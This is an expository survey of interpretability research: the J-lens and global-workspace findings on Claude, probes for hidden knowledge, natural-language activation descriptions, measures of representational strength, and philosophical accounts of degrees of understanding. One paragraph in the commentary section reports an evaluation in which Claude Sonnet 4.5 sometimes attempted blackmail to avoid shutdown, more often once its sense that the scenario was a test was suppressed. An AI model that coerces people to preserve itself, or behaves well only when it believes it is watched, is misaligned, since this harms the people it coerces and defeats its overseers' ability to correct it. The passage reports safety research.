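Gurnee and colleagues also tested the J-space as a whole. At each token position, across a band of layers, they removed the parts of the activation along the ten most active J-lens vectors. They kept the vectors for the ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal wouldn't simply prevent the model from saying its answer.

With the widest band, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. Scores hardly changed for answering multiple-choice exam questions, judging a text's sentiment or a sentence's grammar, or finding an answer in a given passage. But Claude became much worse at analogies, summaries, translation, trivia questions, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets. On these tasks it did worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Claude did much better on school mathematics problems when it could write out the steps than when it had to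 answer directly, perhaps because the written steps replaced the ones it would otherwise have kept in the J-space.

The researchers describe the surviving abilities as automatic and the impaired ones as flexible. It is hard to tell in advance which tasks are which, since answering a trivia question may need only one remembered fact. The researchers suggest that automatic processing in language models could be defined as processing that does not depend on the J-space. But then the claim that automatic tasks do not need the J-space would be true by definition. The line-length experiment is better evidence for the distinction, because the researchers had an independent reason to expect that continuing the text would be automatic.

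### How much fits, and how it spreads

About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, but they don't necessarily represent 25 separate thoughts. A word may appear in the lens because it fits the general topic, whether or not Claude has read it. When Claude had read only the word "shark" in a list, the lens already showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". With a list of 80 related words, nearly all of them appeared in the lens after Claude had read the first few. With unrelated words, only about six of those already read were in the lens at any point, and only one or two in a single layer.

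Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to a global workspace. According to global workspace theory, information in the brain becomes consciously accessible when a shared system broadcasts it to many specialised processes. They looked for similar broadcasting in Claude's weights, but do not claim that Claude has subjective experience. In the middle layers, the MLPs amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and some attention heads specialised in copying J-space content from one token to another. The researchers also planted a concept in the activations and asked Claude whether it detected an implanted thought. Switching off the 1% of heads that were best at copying J-space content reduced correct reports from 54% to 9%, but changed the predicted next token at only 5% of positions in ordinary text.

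The theory also predicts that the brain settles on one interpretation of an ambiguous input. The researchers mixed the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. The same sharp switch occurred in the full activation, so it is not unique to the J-space.

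### Limits and outside commentary

The lens only approximates whatever content the model can report. It has one vector per token, so it shows a concept such as "prompt injection" (a hidden instruction planted in text that a model reads) as two separate entries, "prompt" and "injection". It also does not show how concepts relate to each other. For example, "spider", "legs" and "eight" could all appear without any indication that the spider has eight legs. The researchers cannot make sense of some lists, and the lists from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise, though reportable content may exist there in a form the lens cannot read. The researchers also do not know what mechanism puts content into the J-space.

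Anthropic invited several outside researchers to assess the work. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, call the findings a landmark in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, written with colleagues. They also stress differences from the brain. For example, brain activity can circulate through loops, whereas activations pass through a transformer's layers in only one direction.

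In the same commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study AI consciousness, distinguish three claims:

- Some representations are available for report and reasoning.
- These representations form one connected system, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects.
- That system also has the other features of a global workspace, such as connecting separate specialised modules.

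They find the evidence for the first claim strong and the evidence for the others incomplete. They worry mainly that the lens picks out directions with large effects on later words, which might all influence many parts of the model even if they had little else in common. The experiments on specialised attention heads are some evidence for a shared mechanism, but the scores are averages, and the heads may carry only parts of the J-space.

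Nanda's commentary includes a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported. The experiments on multilingual questions and typing errors worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because the model was weaker or because of mistakes in the replication. In two-hop questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate fact. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. For example, a model could get Paris by combining a general direction for "French" with one for "capital city", without first identifying France. Nanda is still convinced by the evidence that models store intermediate results in a shared form, partly because of Anthropic's results on poetry and arithmetic, where this shortcut is harder to imagine.

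Nanda is more cautious about a safety experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the scenario. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for such words, the share of responses in which Claude explicitly called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 responses. Claude may have behaved better before the removal because it recognised a test. But removing these vectors also makes it harder for the model to write the words in its reasoning, which could change its later decisions.

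### Answers that a probe finds and the model does not give

Some information fails to reach a model's answers even when the question calls for it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure this for factual questions. Given a method for scoring possible answers, they define knowledge of a fact as

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the incorrect one) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

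They call a scoring method external if it uses only the probabilities the model assigns to words, and internal if it can also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a clearly higher average K than every external one.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These were the scores from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google:

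| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it true | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

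There are eight pairs because each of the two correct answers is compared with four incorrect ones. The probe ranks all eight correctly, even though it gives "Volvo Buses" a probability below one half. K depends only on the order of the scores.

The study covered about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They trained the probe on a separate set of questions. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than that of the best external method; it was 57% higher for Gemma and 14% higher for Llama 3 8B. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

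This is good evidence that the activations contain information the models rarely express. But the probe reads the activation after someone has supplied a candidate answer, so it tests recognition. A model may recognise "Volvo Buses" without being able to reliably retrieve the name from the question alone. The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible external method, and Gekhman and colleagues tested three. Asking the models whether an answer was true already worked much better than using the probability that they would write it, so a better question might reveal more.

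Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, found a larger gap on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Their 80 items contradicted common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer, and the models were supposed to answer from the description. In all eight models they tested, a linear probe recovered the right answer at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time.

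The probe beat a control trained on shuffled labels by 30 to 36 percentage points. Applying the model's output step directly to the same intermediate activations gave only 50% to 58% accuracy. The answer was therefore explicit to a trained linear probe but not to the model's own output step. However, the probe may be detecting something fairly simple. Its accuracy was 96.9% even on the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, so the activations might encode the direction in which the prompt states a relation without encoding the result of any causal reasoning.

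Ding and Zhang also tested whether the content had any effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the direction they had found eliminated 96% of the difference between the model's outputs for pairs of ordinary questions with opposite answers. Removing a random direction had almost no effect. Yet pushing the activation along the direction changed accuracy on the contradictory questions by at most 2.5 points. Replacing the whole activation with one from a matching common-sense question corrected 57% of the wrong answers, but the replacement came from late in the network, so it may have already contained the other question's answer. The direction affects the model's output, but these results do not show that the model could give the right answer if it read that direction better.

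### Scoring a description in ordinary language

The Jacobian lens produces separate words, and a probe answers only the question it was trained on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a language model to describe an activation in full sentences. Nobody has a correct description to compare these with, so the researchers test whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the text:

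1. A model called the verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z.
2. A second model, the reconstructor, receives only z and produces an activation ĥ.
3. The error is the squared distance between h and ĥ.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error, and uses reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

Both models start as copies of the one under study. They first practise on summaries of the text that produced each activation, because otherwise the verbaliser writes nonsense. The final score is the fraction of variance explained:

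FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

The score is 0 if the reconstructor always produces the average activation and 1 if it reconstructs every activation perfectly. For example, if the activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the score is 0.7. In the experiments, scores were about 0.3 to 0.4 after the practice on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

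A score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the statements in a description are true, because the reconstructor could use the style or theme of the text and ignore a false detail. The descriptions often contain invented details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king who is not in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. A description could also, in principle, score well and still omit what matters most, because variance is a poor guide to importance. For example, the J-space part of Claude's activations has less than a tenth of their variance but a large influence on Claude's answers.

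The researchers therefore tested some descriptions by editing them. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". They replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

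Descriptions can also lead researchers to causes they would not have thought to probe for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which helped the researchers find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. However, the verbaliser is a whole language model trained to describe activations, and is far more powerful than a linear probe. An accurate description shows that the verbaliser can recover the content from the activation, but Claude may still be unable to report it.

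## Strength of representation, and whether one scale can grade it

A language model can use some information that it cannot report. Developmental psychologists have found a similar pattern in infants, who often seem to know something when tested one way but not another. One explanation is that representations vary in strength, and some tests require stronger representations than others. If so, every representation might fit on a single scale, from barely present to fully explicit.

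### Strong enough to look but not to reach

Infants as young as 3.5 months look longer at impossible events involving hidden objects, which suggests that they expect a hidden object to still be there. Yet they don't retrieve hidden toys until they are about eight months old. Some psychologists thought that younger infants know the toy is there but can't yet act on one object to get another, such as pulling away a cloth to get the toy.

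In *Rethinking Infant Knowledge* (1997), Munakata, McClelland and colleagues tested this explanation by training seven-month-olds in the actions needed to retrieve a toy, then comparing trials with the toy visible and trials with it hidden. Both kinds of trial required the same actions, but the infants made more retrievals guided by the toy when they could see it. A lack of skill therefore can't fully explain why they fail with hidden toys.

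The researchers built neural networks to show how a weak representation could explain the results. A lower level of the network represents the objects that are currently visible. A higher level receives this information along with its own previous state, so it can keep representing a toy that has gone behind a screen. It also predicts what will be visible next, for example that the toy will reappear when the screen moves. A wrong prediction is the signal to look longer. With experience, the connections that maintain the representation of the hidden toy gradually strengthen.

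Suppose the representation of a hidden toy starts at strength 1 and keeps 70% of its strength at each time step. After three steps, its strength is 0.34. If predicting that the toy will reappear requires a strength of 0.3 and reaching for it requires 0.6, the network will register a prediction error when the toy fails to reappear but will not reach for it. If further learning raises the 70% to 90%, the strength after three steps is 0.73, which is enough for both.

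This account also fits the finding that five-month-olds reach for objects in the dark. A screen gives visual evidence that no toy is present, which the representation has to overcome, whereas darkness gives no evidence either way.

*Connectionist models of development* (Munakata and McClelland, 2003) describes later models in which two kinds of representation compete. An active representation is a pattern of activity that the network currently maintains. A latent representation is a change in the connection weights left by earlier behaviour. *Active versus latent representations* (Morton and Munakata, 2002) uses this distinction to model a card-sorting task. Three-year-olds who have been sorting cards by colour usually continue to do so after an adult tells them to sort by shape, even though they answer correctly when asked where trucks go in the shape game. In the model, a weak active representation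 of the new rule is enough to answer the question, because the old habit produces no competing answer. When the model has to sort a card showing a red truck, the two rules conflict, and it follows the old habit and sorts by colour.

Whether a representation is strong enough therefore depends partly on what it competes with and partly on the system that reads it. Infants sometimes reach for a toy in its old hiding place while looking at the new one. A network reproduced this behaviour, but only after its designer made the gaze system update more often than the reaching system, to reflect that infants in these experiments are freer to look than to reach. These models show that differences in strength could explain the infants' behaviour, but they do not rule out other explanations, such as separate representations for looking and reaching.

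### Strength, stability and distinctiveness

Cleeremans and Jiménez (2001), in *Implicit learning and consciousness*, apply a similar idea to adults. They argue that implicit and explicit knowledge differ only in degree, along three dimensions:

- **Strength:** how many units take part in the pattern of activity, and how active they are.
- **Stability:** how long the system can maintain the pattern.
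- **Distinctiveness:** how little the pattern overlaps with those for similar things.

They call the combination "quality of representation" and describe three regions along it. Low-quality representations are implicit and affect behaviour only in combination with other cues. Better ones are explicit, meaning they can determine a response by themselves and the person can control their influence. The strongest are automatic and hard to suppress. For example, people naming the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue find it hard to ignore the word.

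On this view, a representation's influence on behaviour increases with its quality, but control over it is greatest at intermediate quality. So even if quality were a single number, a higher number would not be better in every respect.

Cleeremans and Jiménez do not give a formula for combining the three dimensions, and one network can rank higher than another on one dimension but lower on a different one. Suppose one network represents "dog" as (5, 4) and "cat" as (4, 5), while another uses (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first network's representations are about six times as strong, measured by length, but they overlap almost completely, while the second network's do not overlap at all. In both networks, the difference between "dog" and "cat" is (1, −1), so with the same amount of noise, a linear probe would distinguish them equally well, and its accuracy would not show that the networks differ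 in strength and distinctiveness.

The two theories also disagree about what counts as a representation. Cleeremans and Jiménez restrict the term to patterns of activity, and hold that the knowledge in connection weights is never directly available to the system. Probes read activations, so they could detect the active rule in the card-sorting model. They would detect the latent habit only through its effects on activity.

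### Shares of variance

In artificial networks, researchers often measure the strength of a property by how much of the variance in the activations it accounts for. Suppose an activation is (3s, t), where s and t are independent properties that are equally likely to be +1 or −1. The first number has variance 9 and the second has variance 1, so s accounts for 90% of the total and t for 10%. A linear probe can read both perfectly, and the next layer can make up for the difference by giving t three times as much weight.

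In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found that training produces such imbalances. They trained networks to compute several properties of the same inputs, and designed the tasks so that each property played a similar role in the computation. The networks learned the properties equally well, but some properties accounted for much more of the variance in the activations than others. Properties that were simpler or learned earlier tended to account for more of the variance. In transformers, so did properties the model had to output earlier in a sequence.

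The share of variance is therefore a poor guide to how well a network computes a property and, as with the J-space, to how much the property matters. A researcher who examines only the directions with the most variance may find the simple properties and miss equally important ones that are harder to compute.

### Predicting activations from properties

An ordinary probe can't show how large a part a property plays in an activation. In the example above, it scores 100% on both s and t. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, therefore reverse the direction of probing. Their encoding probe predicts the activation from known properties of the input:

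1. Describe each input by several properties, such as its grammar, its words and the identity of the speaker.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the activation from all these properties together.
3. On new inputs, measure the unexplained variance, which is 1 minus the fraction of variance explained.
4. Leave out one property, fit the regression again and see how much the unexplained variance rises.

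In the example, the regression with both properties leaves nothing unexplained. Leaving out s raises the unexplained variance to 0.9, and leaving out t raises it to 0.1.

Shen and colleagues tried this on wav2vec2, a speech model with twelve layers. At the best layer for each task, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3% (averaged over the possible labels). These figures are hard to compare because the tasks differ in difficulty and number of labels. With the encoding probe, speech sounds contributed more to the activations than speaker identity did.

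The results were different for a version of the model trained further to recognise speakers. In its upper layers, leaving out the speaker's identity raised the unexplained variance almost to 1, while leaving out the speech sounds hardly changed it. An ordinary probe could still identify the sounds in these layers better than a simple baseline, so the information was still there, but it accounted for very little of the variance in the activations.

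The method also helps separate properties that tend to occur together, such as a word's identity and its part of speech. In BERT, leaving out either the grammatical properties or the word embeddings raised the unexplained variance, so each explained some variance that the other did not. However, if two properties always agreed, leaving out only one would change nothing, because the other would explain the same variance. Researchers need to leave out both to measure their joint contribution.

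The number of dimensions used to describe a property also affects the result. Shen and colleagues described words with 100 numbers and acoustics with 25. When they compressed the word descriptions to 25 numbers, the words' contribution to wav2vec2's activations fell to 57% of its original size, and with ten numbers to 29%. Comparing the same property across models is therefore safer than comparing different properties within one model. Like an ordinary probe, the method can't show whether the network uses the property.

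### How much noise a representation tolerates

Probe accuracy stops being informative once it nears 100%. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, proposes measuring how easily noise disrupts the probe. The procedure is to train a linear probe on ordinary activations, then add random noise to the test activations and increase it until accuracy drops below 60%. The standard deviation of the noise at that point is the critical noise. A representation with low critical noise is fragile.

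Suppose one neuron stores a yes-or-no label as +1 or −1, and a probe reads its sign. With normally distributed noise, accuracy drops to 60% when the standard deviation reaches about 3.9, which is the critical noise. The network could double this figure by storing the label as +2 or −2, or by storing four copies of the original, since averaging four copies halves the noise. Critical noise therefore depends on both the separation between labels and the amount of redundancy, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

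Reblitz-Richardson applied the method to 37 snapshots of OLMo-2 1B from the first 36,000 steps of its training. The probes had to distinguish morally loaded sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman", from neutral ones, such as "She greeted the woman". These are averages over the model's layers:

| Training step | Probe accuracy | Critical noise | Critical noise, adjusted for scale |
|---|---|---|---|
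| 4,000 | 94% | 18.3 | 13.8 |
| 36,000 | 95% | 4.7 | 15.0 |

The third column shows a large decline that does not appear in accuracy, but it disappeared when Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to a standard size. Rescaling matters because a fixed amount of noise does less damage when activations are large, and their size varies between layers and over training. It also removed most of an apparent difference between layers. At step 36,000, the late layers tolerated about seven times as much noise as the early ones before rescaling, but only about twice as much after it. So once probe accuracy had levelled off, fragility did not reliably distinguish later stages of training either.

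A smaller result held after the adjustment. Reblitz-Richardson trained separate copies of the step-1,000 model on fables and fairy tales, repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and writing by Darwin. Probe accuracy at the best layer was 74% or 75% for all three. The copy trained on repeated statements had an adjusted critical noise of 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. However, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the copies trained on statements and stories ran from 0.01 to 0.91, so this is only weak evidence that fragility can reveal a difference that accuracy doesn't.

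### Two codes that change places

Each of these measures produces a number, but they may not all measure the same thing. A small example shows that even probe accuracy alone can rank two codes in opposite orders.

Suppose the input is two fair bits, x1 and x2, and the label is their exclusive-or. Code P stores the label in one bit, but 10% of the time the stored bit is wrong. Code Q stores x1 and x2 without any errors. These are the highest accuracies that each kind of reader can reach:

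| Reader | Code P | Code Q |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90% | 75% |
| Non-linear | 90% | 100% |

P is better for the linear reader, which can copy the stored bit but can't compute the exclusive-or. Q is better for the non-linear reader, which can compute the exclusive-or but can't correct P's errors. The ranking by usable information also reverses. P has 0.53 bits with either logistic regression or a small hidden layer, while Q has 0 bits with logistic regression and 1 bit with the hidden layer. Whitney and colleagues found that rankings of such codes can change with the amount of training data. Here the ranking changes with the reader, even when training data is unlimited.

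A weighted average of the two accuracies would give a single score. If the linear reader has weight w, P scores 90 for any w, and Q scores 75w + 100(1 − w), which is 100 − 25w. Q scores higher than P if w is below 0.4 and lower if w is above 0.4, but the codes themselves don't determine the right weight.

Another approach is to rank codes by the simplest reader that reaches a target accuracy. P ranks higher at a target of 85%, because a linear reader is enough, but Q ranks higher at 95%, because no reader of P is that accurate.

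Some comparisons do not depend on these choices. If a third code stored the correct label in one bit every time, both readers would score 100% on it, so any sensible average would rank it above P and Q. Codes can therefore be partly ordered, but some pairs cannot be ranked until someone chooses a reader or a target. A single scale works well once the reader, task and measure are fixed. A researcher can then say, for example, that a property becomes more explicit to a linear reader from one layer to the next.

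### Four dimensions instead of one

Neuroscientists face a similar variety of measures. Pohl, Walker and colleagues, in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence that a brain response represents a property into four dimensions. Their example is a response that might represent whether an apple is ripe:

- **Sensitivity:** the response carries information about ripeness.
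- **Specificity:** most of the variation in the response is due to ripeness.
- **Invariance:** among apples that are equally ripe, the response does not depend on something else, such as colour.
- **Functionality:** the brain uses the response as information about ripeness, for example to decide whether to eat the apple.

Suppose T is the property, R is the response and N is some other feature. The first three dimensions are then

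sensitivity = I(T; R) / H(T)

specificity = I(T; R) / H(R)

invariance = 1 − I(N; R | T) / H(R | T)

Each measure ranges from 0 to 1. I(N; R | T) is the information that N gives about the response when the property is already known. Functionality has no such formula because it is a claim about cause and effect. The best evidence for it comes from changing the response and observing what happens.

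Sensitivity and specificity can differ greatly because they divide the same information by different totals. If a response reveals exactly how ripe an apple is but varies mostly with the animal's mood, its sensitivity is 1 but its specificity is low.

We can calculate the first three dimensions for the two codes above, using x1 as the other feature:

| Dimension | Code P | Code Q |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to the label | 0.53 | 1 |
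| Specificity to the label | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Invariance to x1 | 1 | 0 |

Q determines the label completely, but only half of its two bits of variation is about the label. Once the label is known, x1 accounts for all the remaining variation in Q, whereas the remaining variation in P is random error. Functionality depends on what later layers do with the code, so it could be high or low for either.

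Pohl and colleagues do not combine the dimensions into a score, and they say no region of this four-dimensional space counts as stronger evidence than another. They think a strong case for a representation usually requires several studies that cover different dimensions.

Research on how the brain represents number shows why. Damage to the parietal cortex impairs people's handling of numbers, and switching off number-sensitive neurons there stops monkeys from responding to number. This is good evidence of functionality. But in some studies, the area's response also depended on the size of the objects. The area might therefore represent a mixture of number and size, and stronger evidence of functionality would not settle whether it does. Pohl and colleagues suggest that its neurons may be tuned specifically to number only when a task requires it.

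The choice of other features also matters. If all the red apples in an experiment are ripe and all the green ones are unripe, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Researchers can avoid this by including apples that are ripe but green. Probes for neural networks need similar controls, such as the spelling exceptions that Kim and Lee used to study "a" and "an".

Pohl and colleagues note that in the brain, specificity and invariance to complex properties such as an object's category tend to rise from one stage of processing to the next, although sensitivity cannot rise. In a typical transformer, each activation identifies its input, so the exact values of all three dimensions are the same at every layer. They can still vary between layers for part of the activation, such as one neuron or direction.

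In practice, researchers estimate sensitivity with a decoder, whose score is only a lower bound. The decoder may extract more information about ripeness than about colour even when the response is more sensitive to colour, because some of the colour information is in a form it can't decode. Pohl and colleagues note that some researchers deliberately restrict the decoder to model how the next stage of the brain decodes the response. The estimate is then closer to a measure of explicitness than of sensitivity.

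### The measures compared

The table lists the main measures used for neural networks. Their scores are not interchangeable, because they grade different things for different readers.

| Measure | What it grades | Reader | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe accuracy | How well a weighted sum recovers the content | A linear probe | It misses non-linear codes and can find content the network does not use |
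| Selectivity | How much better a probe does on real labels than on random ones | The chosen probe | It can be low just because the activations identify words clearly |
| Description length | How much a probe has to learn | The chosen probe and training procedure | Rankings can change with the size of the dataset |
| Usable information | How many bits the best allowed predictor can extract | The chosen family of predictors | It ignores how many examples are needed to find that predictor |
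| Representational complexity | How many neurons must be read together | Any function of a group of neurons | It ignores how complicated the function is |
| Encoding probe | How much of the activation a property accounts for | None, since it predicts the activation | Properties described with more numbers can seem more important |
| Fragility | How much noise a probe tolerates | The chosen probe | Larger activations seem more robust |
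| Removal experiment | How much behaviour depends on the content | The network's later layers | Spare copies can hide use, and damage to other content can mimic it |
| Interchange accuracy | How often swaps have the predicted effect | The later layers, through an alignment map | A flexible map can do the computation itself |
| Report and reuse | Whether the model can state the content and apply it | The processes that produce the model's answers | A poor question can make available content seem absent |

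## What it means to understand something to a degree

Researchers could show that a system represents a dozen facts about the tides, each in a form that every later step of its computation can use, without learning how well it understands the tides. The system might hold the facts without connecting them, or fail to apply them to an unfamiliar coast. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have accounts of what makes one understanding better than another. They developed most of these for people, though a few recent ones concern AI systems.

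### Why understanding has degrees

Philosophers usually treat knowledge as all or nothing, but most think understanding comes in degrees. Wei (2026) illustrates this in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* with the question of why the Earth orbits the Sun. A child may say that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round. A physics student can give a better explanation, and a researcher a better one still. All three know that the Earth orbits the Sun, but they understand why to different degrees.

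A person can also know many facts about a subject without understanding it well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorises facts from a textbook.

Understanding why something happened differs from understanding a subject. Someone understands why a house burned down if they grasp how faulty wiring started the fire, but not if they wrongly blame an arsonist. Understanding a subject, such as climate change, involves grasping many such explanations and how they fit together. Most philosophers allow it to include some false beliefs, since otherwise an expert who made a single minor mistake would not understand the subject.

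### Closeness to complete knowledge

According to *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding* (Kelp, 2017), someone with "fully comprehensive and maximally well-connected knowledge" of a subject understands it as well as anyone could. The closer a person comes to having such knowledge, the better they understand the subject.

The knowledge has to be well connected because a person could learn each fact about a subject from a different informant and never put the facts together. Knowledge is well connected when a person's beliefs are based on one another in ways that reflect which facts explain or support which others. Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, give the example of a falling cannonball. Newton's law of gravitation explains the fall, and so does the conservation of energy. Someone could know both explanations without realising that energy conservation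 follows from Newton's law.

Counting the propositions a person knows is therefore a poor measure of understanding. Kelp adds that understanding can be broad or deep, so people can approach the maximum by different routes. Instead of a formula, Kelp offers a test for clear cases. Person A understands a subject better than person B if:

- A believes everything about the subject that B believes.
- A knows everything relevant that B knows, and something more.
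- A's knowledge includes every connection that B's does.

A's false beliefs do not affect the result of the test. Suppose A believes everything B does and knows one more fact, but also believes a hundred falsehoods that B does not. A meets all three conditions, though few people would say that A understands the subject better. Kelp intends the comparison to hold other factors fixed, but the conditions do not require this.

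Another example shows why Kelp requires knowledge, not just true belief. A biologist studies a phenomenon carefully, while the founder of a sect makes up a theory of it that suits the sect. By coincidence, they end up with exactly the same beliefs. They understand the theory equally well, but Kelp argues that the biologist understands the phenomenon better, because the founder's inventions have no connection to it. An account that measures only how coherent and informative their beliefs are would rank them equally.

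Many scientific models are false, which seems to be a problem for this view. The ideal gas law, for example, describes molecules that have no size and do not attract one another, unlike those of any real gas. Kelp replies that scientists do not need to believe the law is literally true. They know the law, how closely real gases approximate it and where it fails, and this brings them closer to complete knowledge of gases.

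### Commitment, grasp, facts and reasons

Baumberger (2019), in *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, doubts that one kind of maximum applies to every subject in every context, and grades understanding directly. On this account, a person understands a subject by means of a theory only if they are sufficiently committed to the theory. How well they understand it depends on three dimensions:

- **Grasp:** how well the person can use the theory.
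- **Answering to the facts:** how closely the theory matches the subject in the respects that matter.
- **Justification:** how good the person's grounds are for accepting the theory.

Commitment means being willing to rely on the theory for some purpose, which does not require believing that it is true. A climate scientist may rely on a simplified model to project global temperature but not rainfall in the Mediterranean. Baumberger treats commitment as a requirement for understanding rather than a dimension of it, because more commitment does not mean better understanding.

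In one disputed example, a scientist called Richard works out a correct model of why the space shuttle Challenger exploded. A cover-up then misleads him into thinking the model is probably wrong. Baumberger says the model makes the explosion understandable to other people, but that Richard does not understand the explosion while he is unwilling to use the model.

To show that the three dimensions are separate, Baumberger compares people who differ in only one of them. Suppose two climate scientists accept the same model on equally good grounds, and both can run it on a computer. Only one can estimate, without running it, how the results would change if part of the model were different. That scientist has a better grasp of the model. If instead their grasp is equal, but one can assess the model's accuracy while the other has to trust colleagues, they differ in justification.

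Improving one dimension can make another worse. A more detailed climate model may match the facts better but be harder to use. Baumberger thinks matching the facts matters more for regional projections and grasp often matters more in teaching, but gives no general formula for weighing them. So the account alone does not determine who understands better when one person has the better grasp and another has the better justification. Baumberger says people can still judge such cases in a given context. Researchers could use some of these judgements to set the weights and others to test them, much as they use separate data to fit and test a model. This would work only if the judgements were reasonably consistent.

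### Who sets the threshold?

People often say that someone "understands" a subject, without mentioning a degree. Kelp and Baumberger both think such a claim is true when the person's understanding passes a threshold that depends on the context. In Kelp's example, primary school teachers discussing exam results may say that an eight-year-old understands human evolution, while a committee choosing a professor of biology would say that the same child does not.

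Bachmann, in *The Epistemology of Understanding*, objects that neither philosopher specifies whose context counts, and answers that it is the context of the speaker who judges whether someone understands. On this view, it is true to say that someone understands why something happens if that person knows some relevant facts, knows how some of them depend on one another, and can use this knowledge to solve every problem the speaker considers relevant. Someone who recites a correct solution without grasping it does not qualify, even if the speaker cares only about the solution.

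Bachmann tells the story of Martin, who explains to his daughter how the Moon causes the tides and says that he understands them. That evening, a physicist tells him about the Sun's influence and other effects he had never heard of. Martin concludes, "I don't understand the tides after all." Bachmann argues that both claims are true, because Martin's daughter and the physicist would raise different problems.

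But "after all" could also mean that Martin is taking back his earlier claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often do this, for example when a student gets a bad grade. Martin had also exaggerated when he said he could tell his daughter "all about the tides". The eight-year-old is better evidence for a threshold that varies, because the teachers and the committee could agree completely about what the child knows.

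### Comparing two students

Suppose three students have learned about the tides, and have no beliefs about them apart from these:

| What the student knows | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most coasts have two high tides a day | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The largest tides come near new and full moon | Yes | No | Yes |
| The smallest tides come near half moon | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tides are weak in nearly enclosed seas | Yes | No | Yes |
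| The Moon's gravity raises a bulge of water on each side of the Earth | No | Yes | Yes |
| Coasts have two high tides a day because the Earth's rotation carries them through both bulges | No | Yes | Yes |

Bachmann describes a subject as layers of facts, with each layer at a different level of detail. Breadth is how much a person knows and connects within one layer, and depth is how far they connect different layers. Ana has more breadth because she knows four patterns in the tides. Ben has more depth because he can connect one of these patterns to its cause.

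By Kelp's test, Carla understands the tides better than Ana or Ben. The test does not rank Ana against Ben, because each knows something the other does not. Ana knows more of the listed facts, but only Ben can work out that there would be about four high tides in 24 hours if the Earth turned twice as fast.

An examiner could rank Ana and Ben by combining breadth and depth into one score. But as with the two codes for exclusive-or, the ranking would depend on how much weight each gets, and nothing about the students determines that. Someone planning a boat trip may prefer to ask Ana, while a physics teacher may be more impressed by Ben.

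A narrower question can make the students comparable. In June 2026, Wei published a logic for comparing how well people understand why a particular statement is true. It uses a series of explanatory standards, numbered from 1 upwards, in which anyone who meets a standard also meets all the lower ones. To meet standard n, a person must know the statement and have an explanation of grade n or higher that holds in every situation they cannot rule out. The person's degree of understanding is the highest standard they meet, or 0 if they meet none. The rule for comparison is:

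i understands why φ better than j if j knows φ and degree(i, φ) > degree(j, φ)

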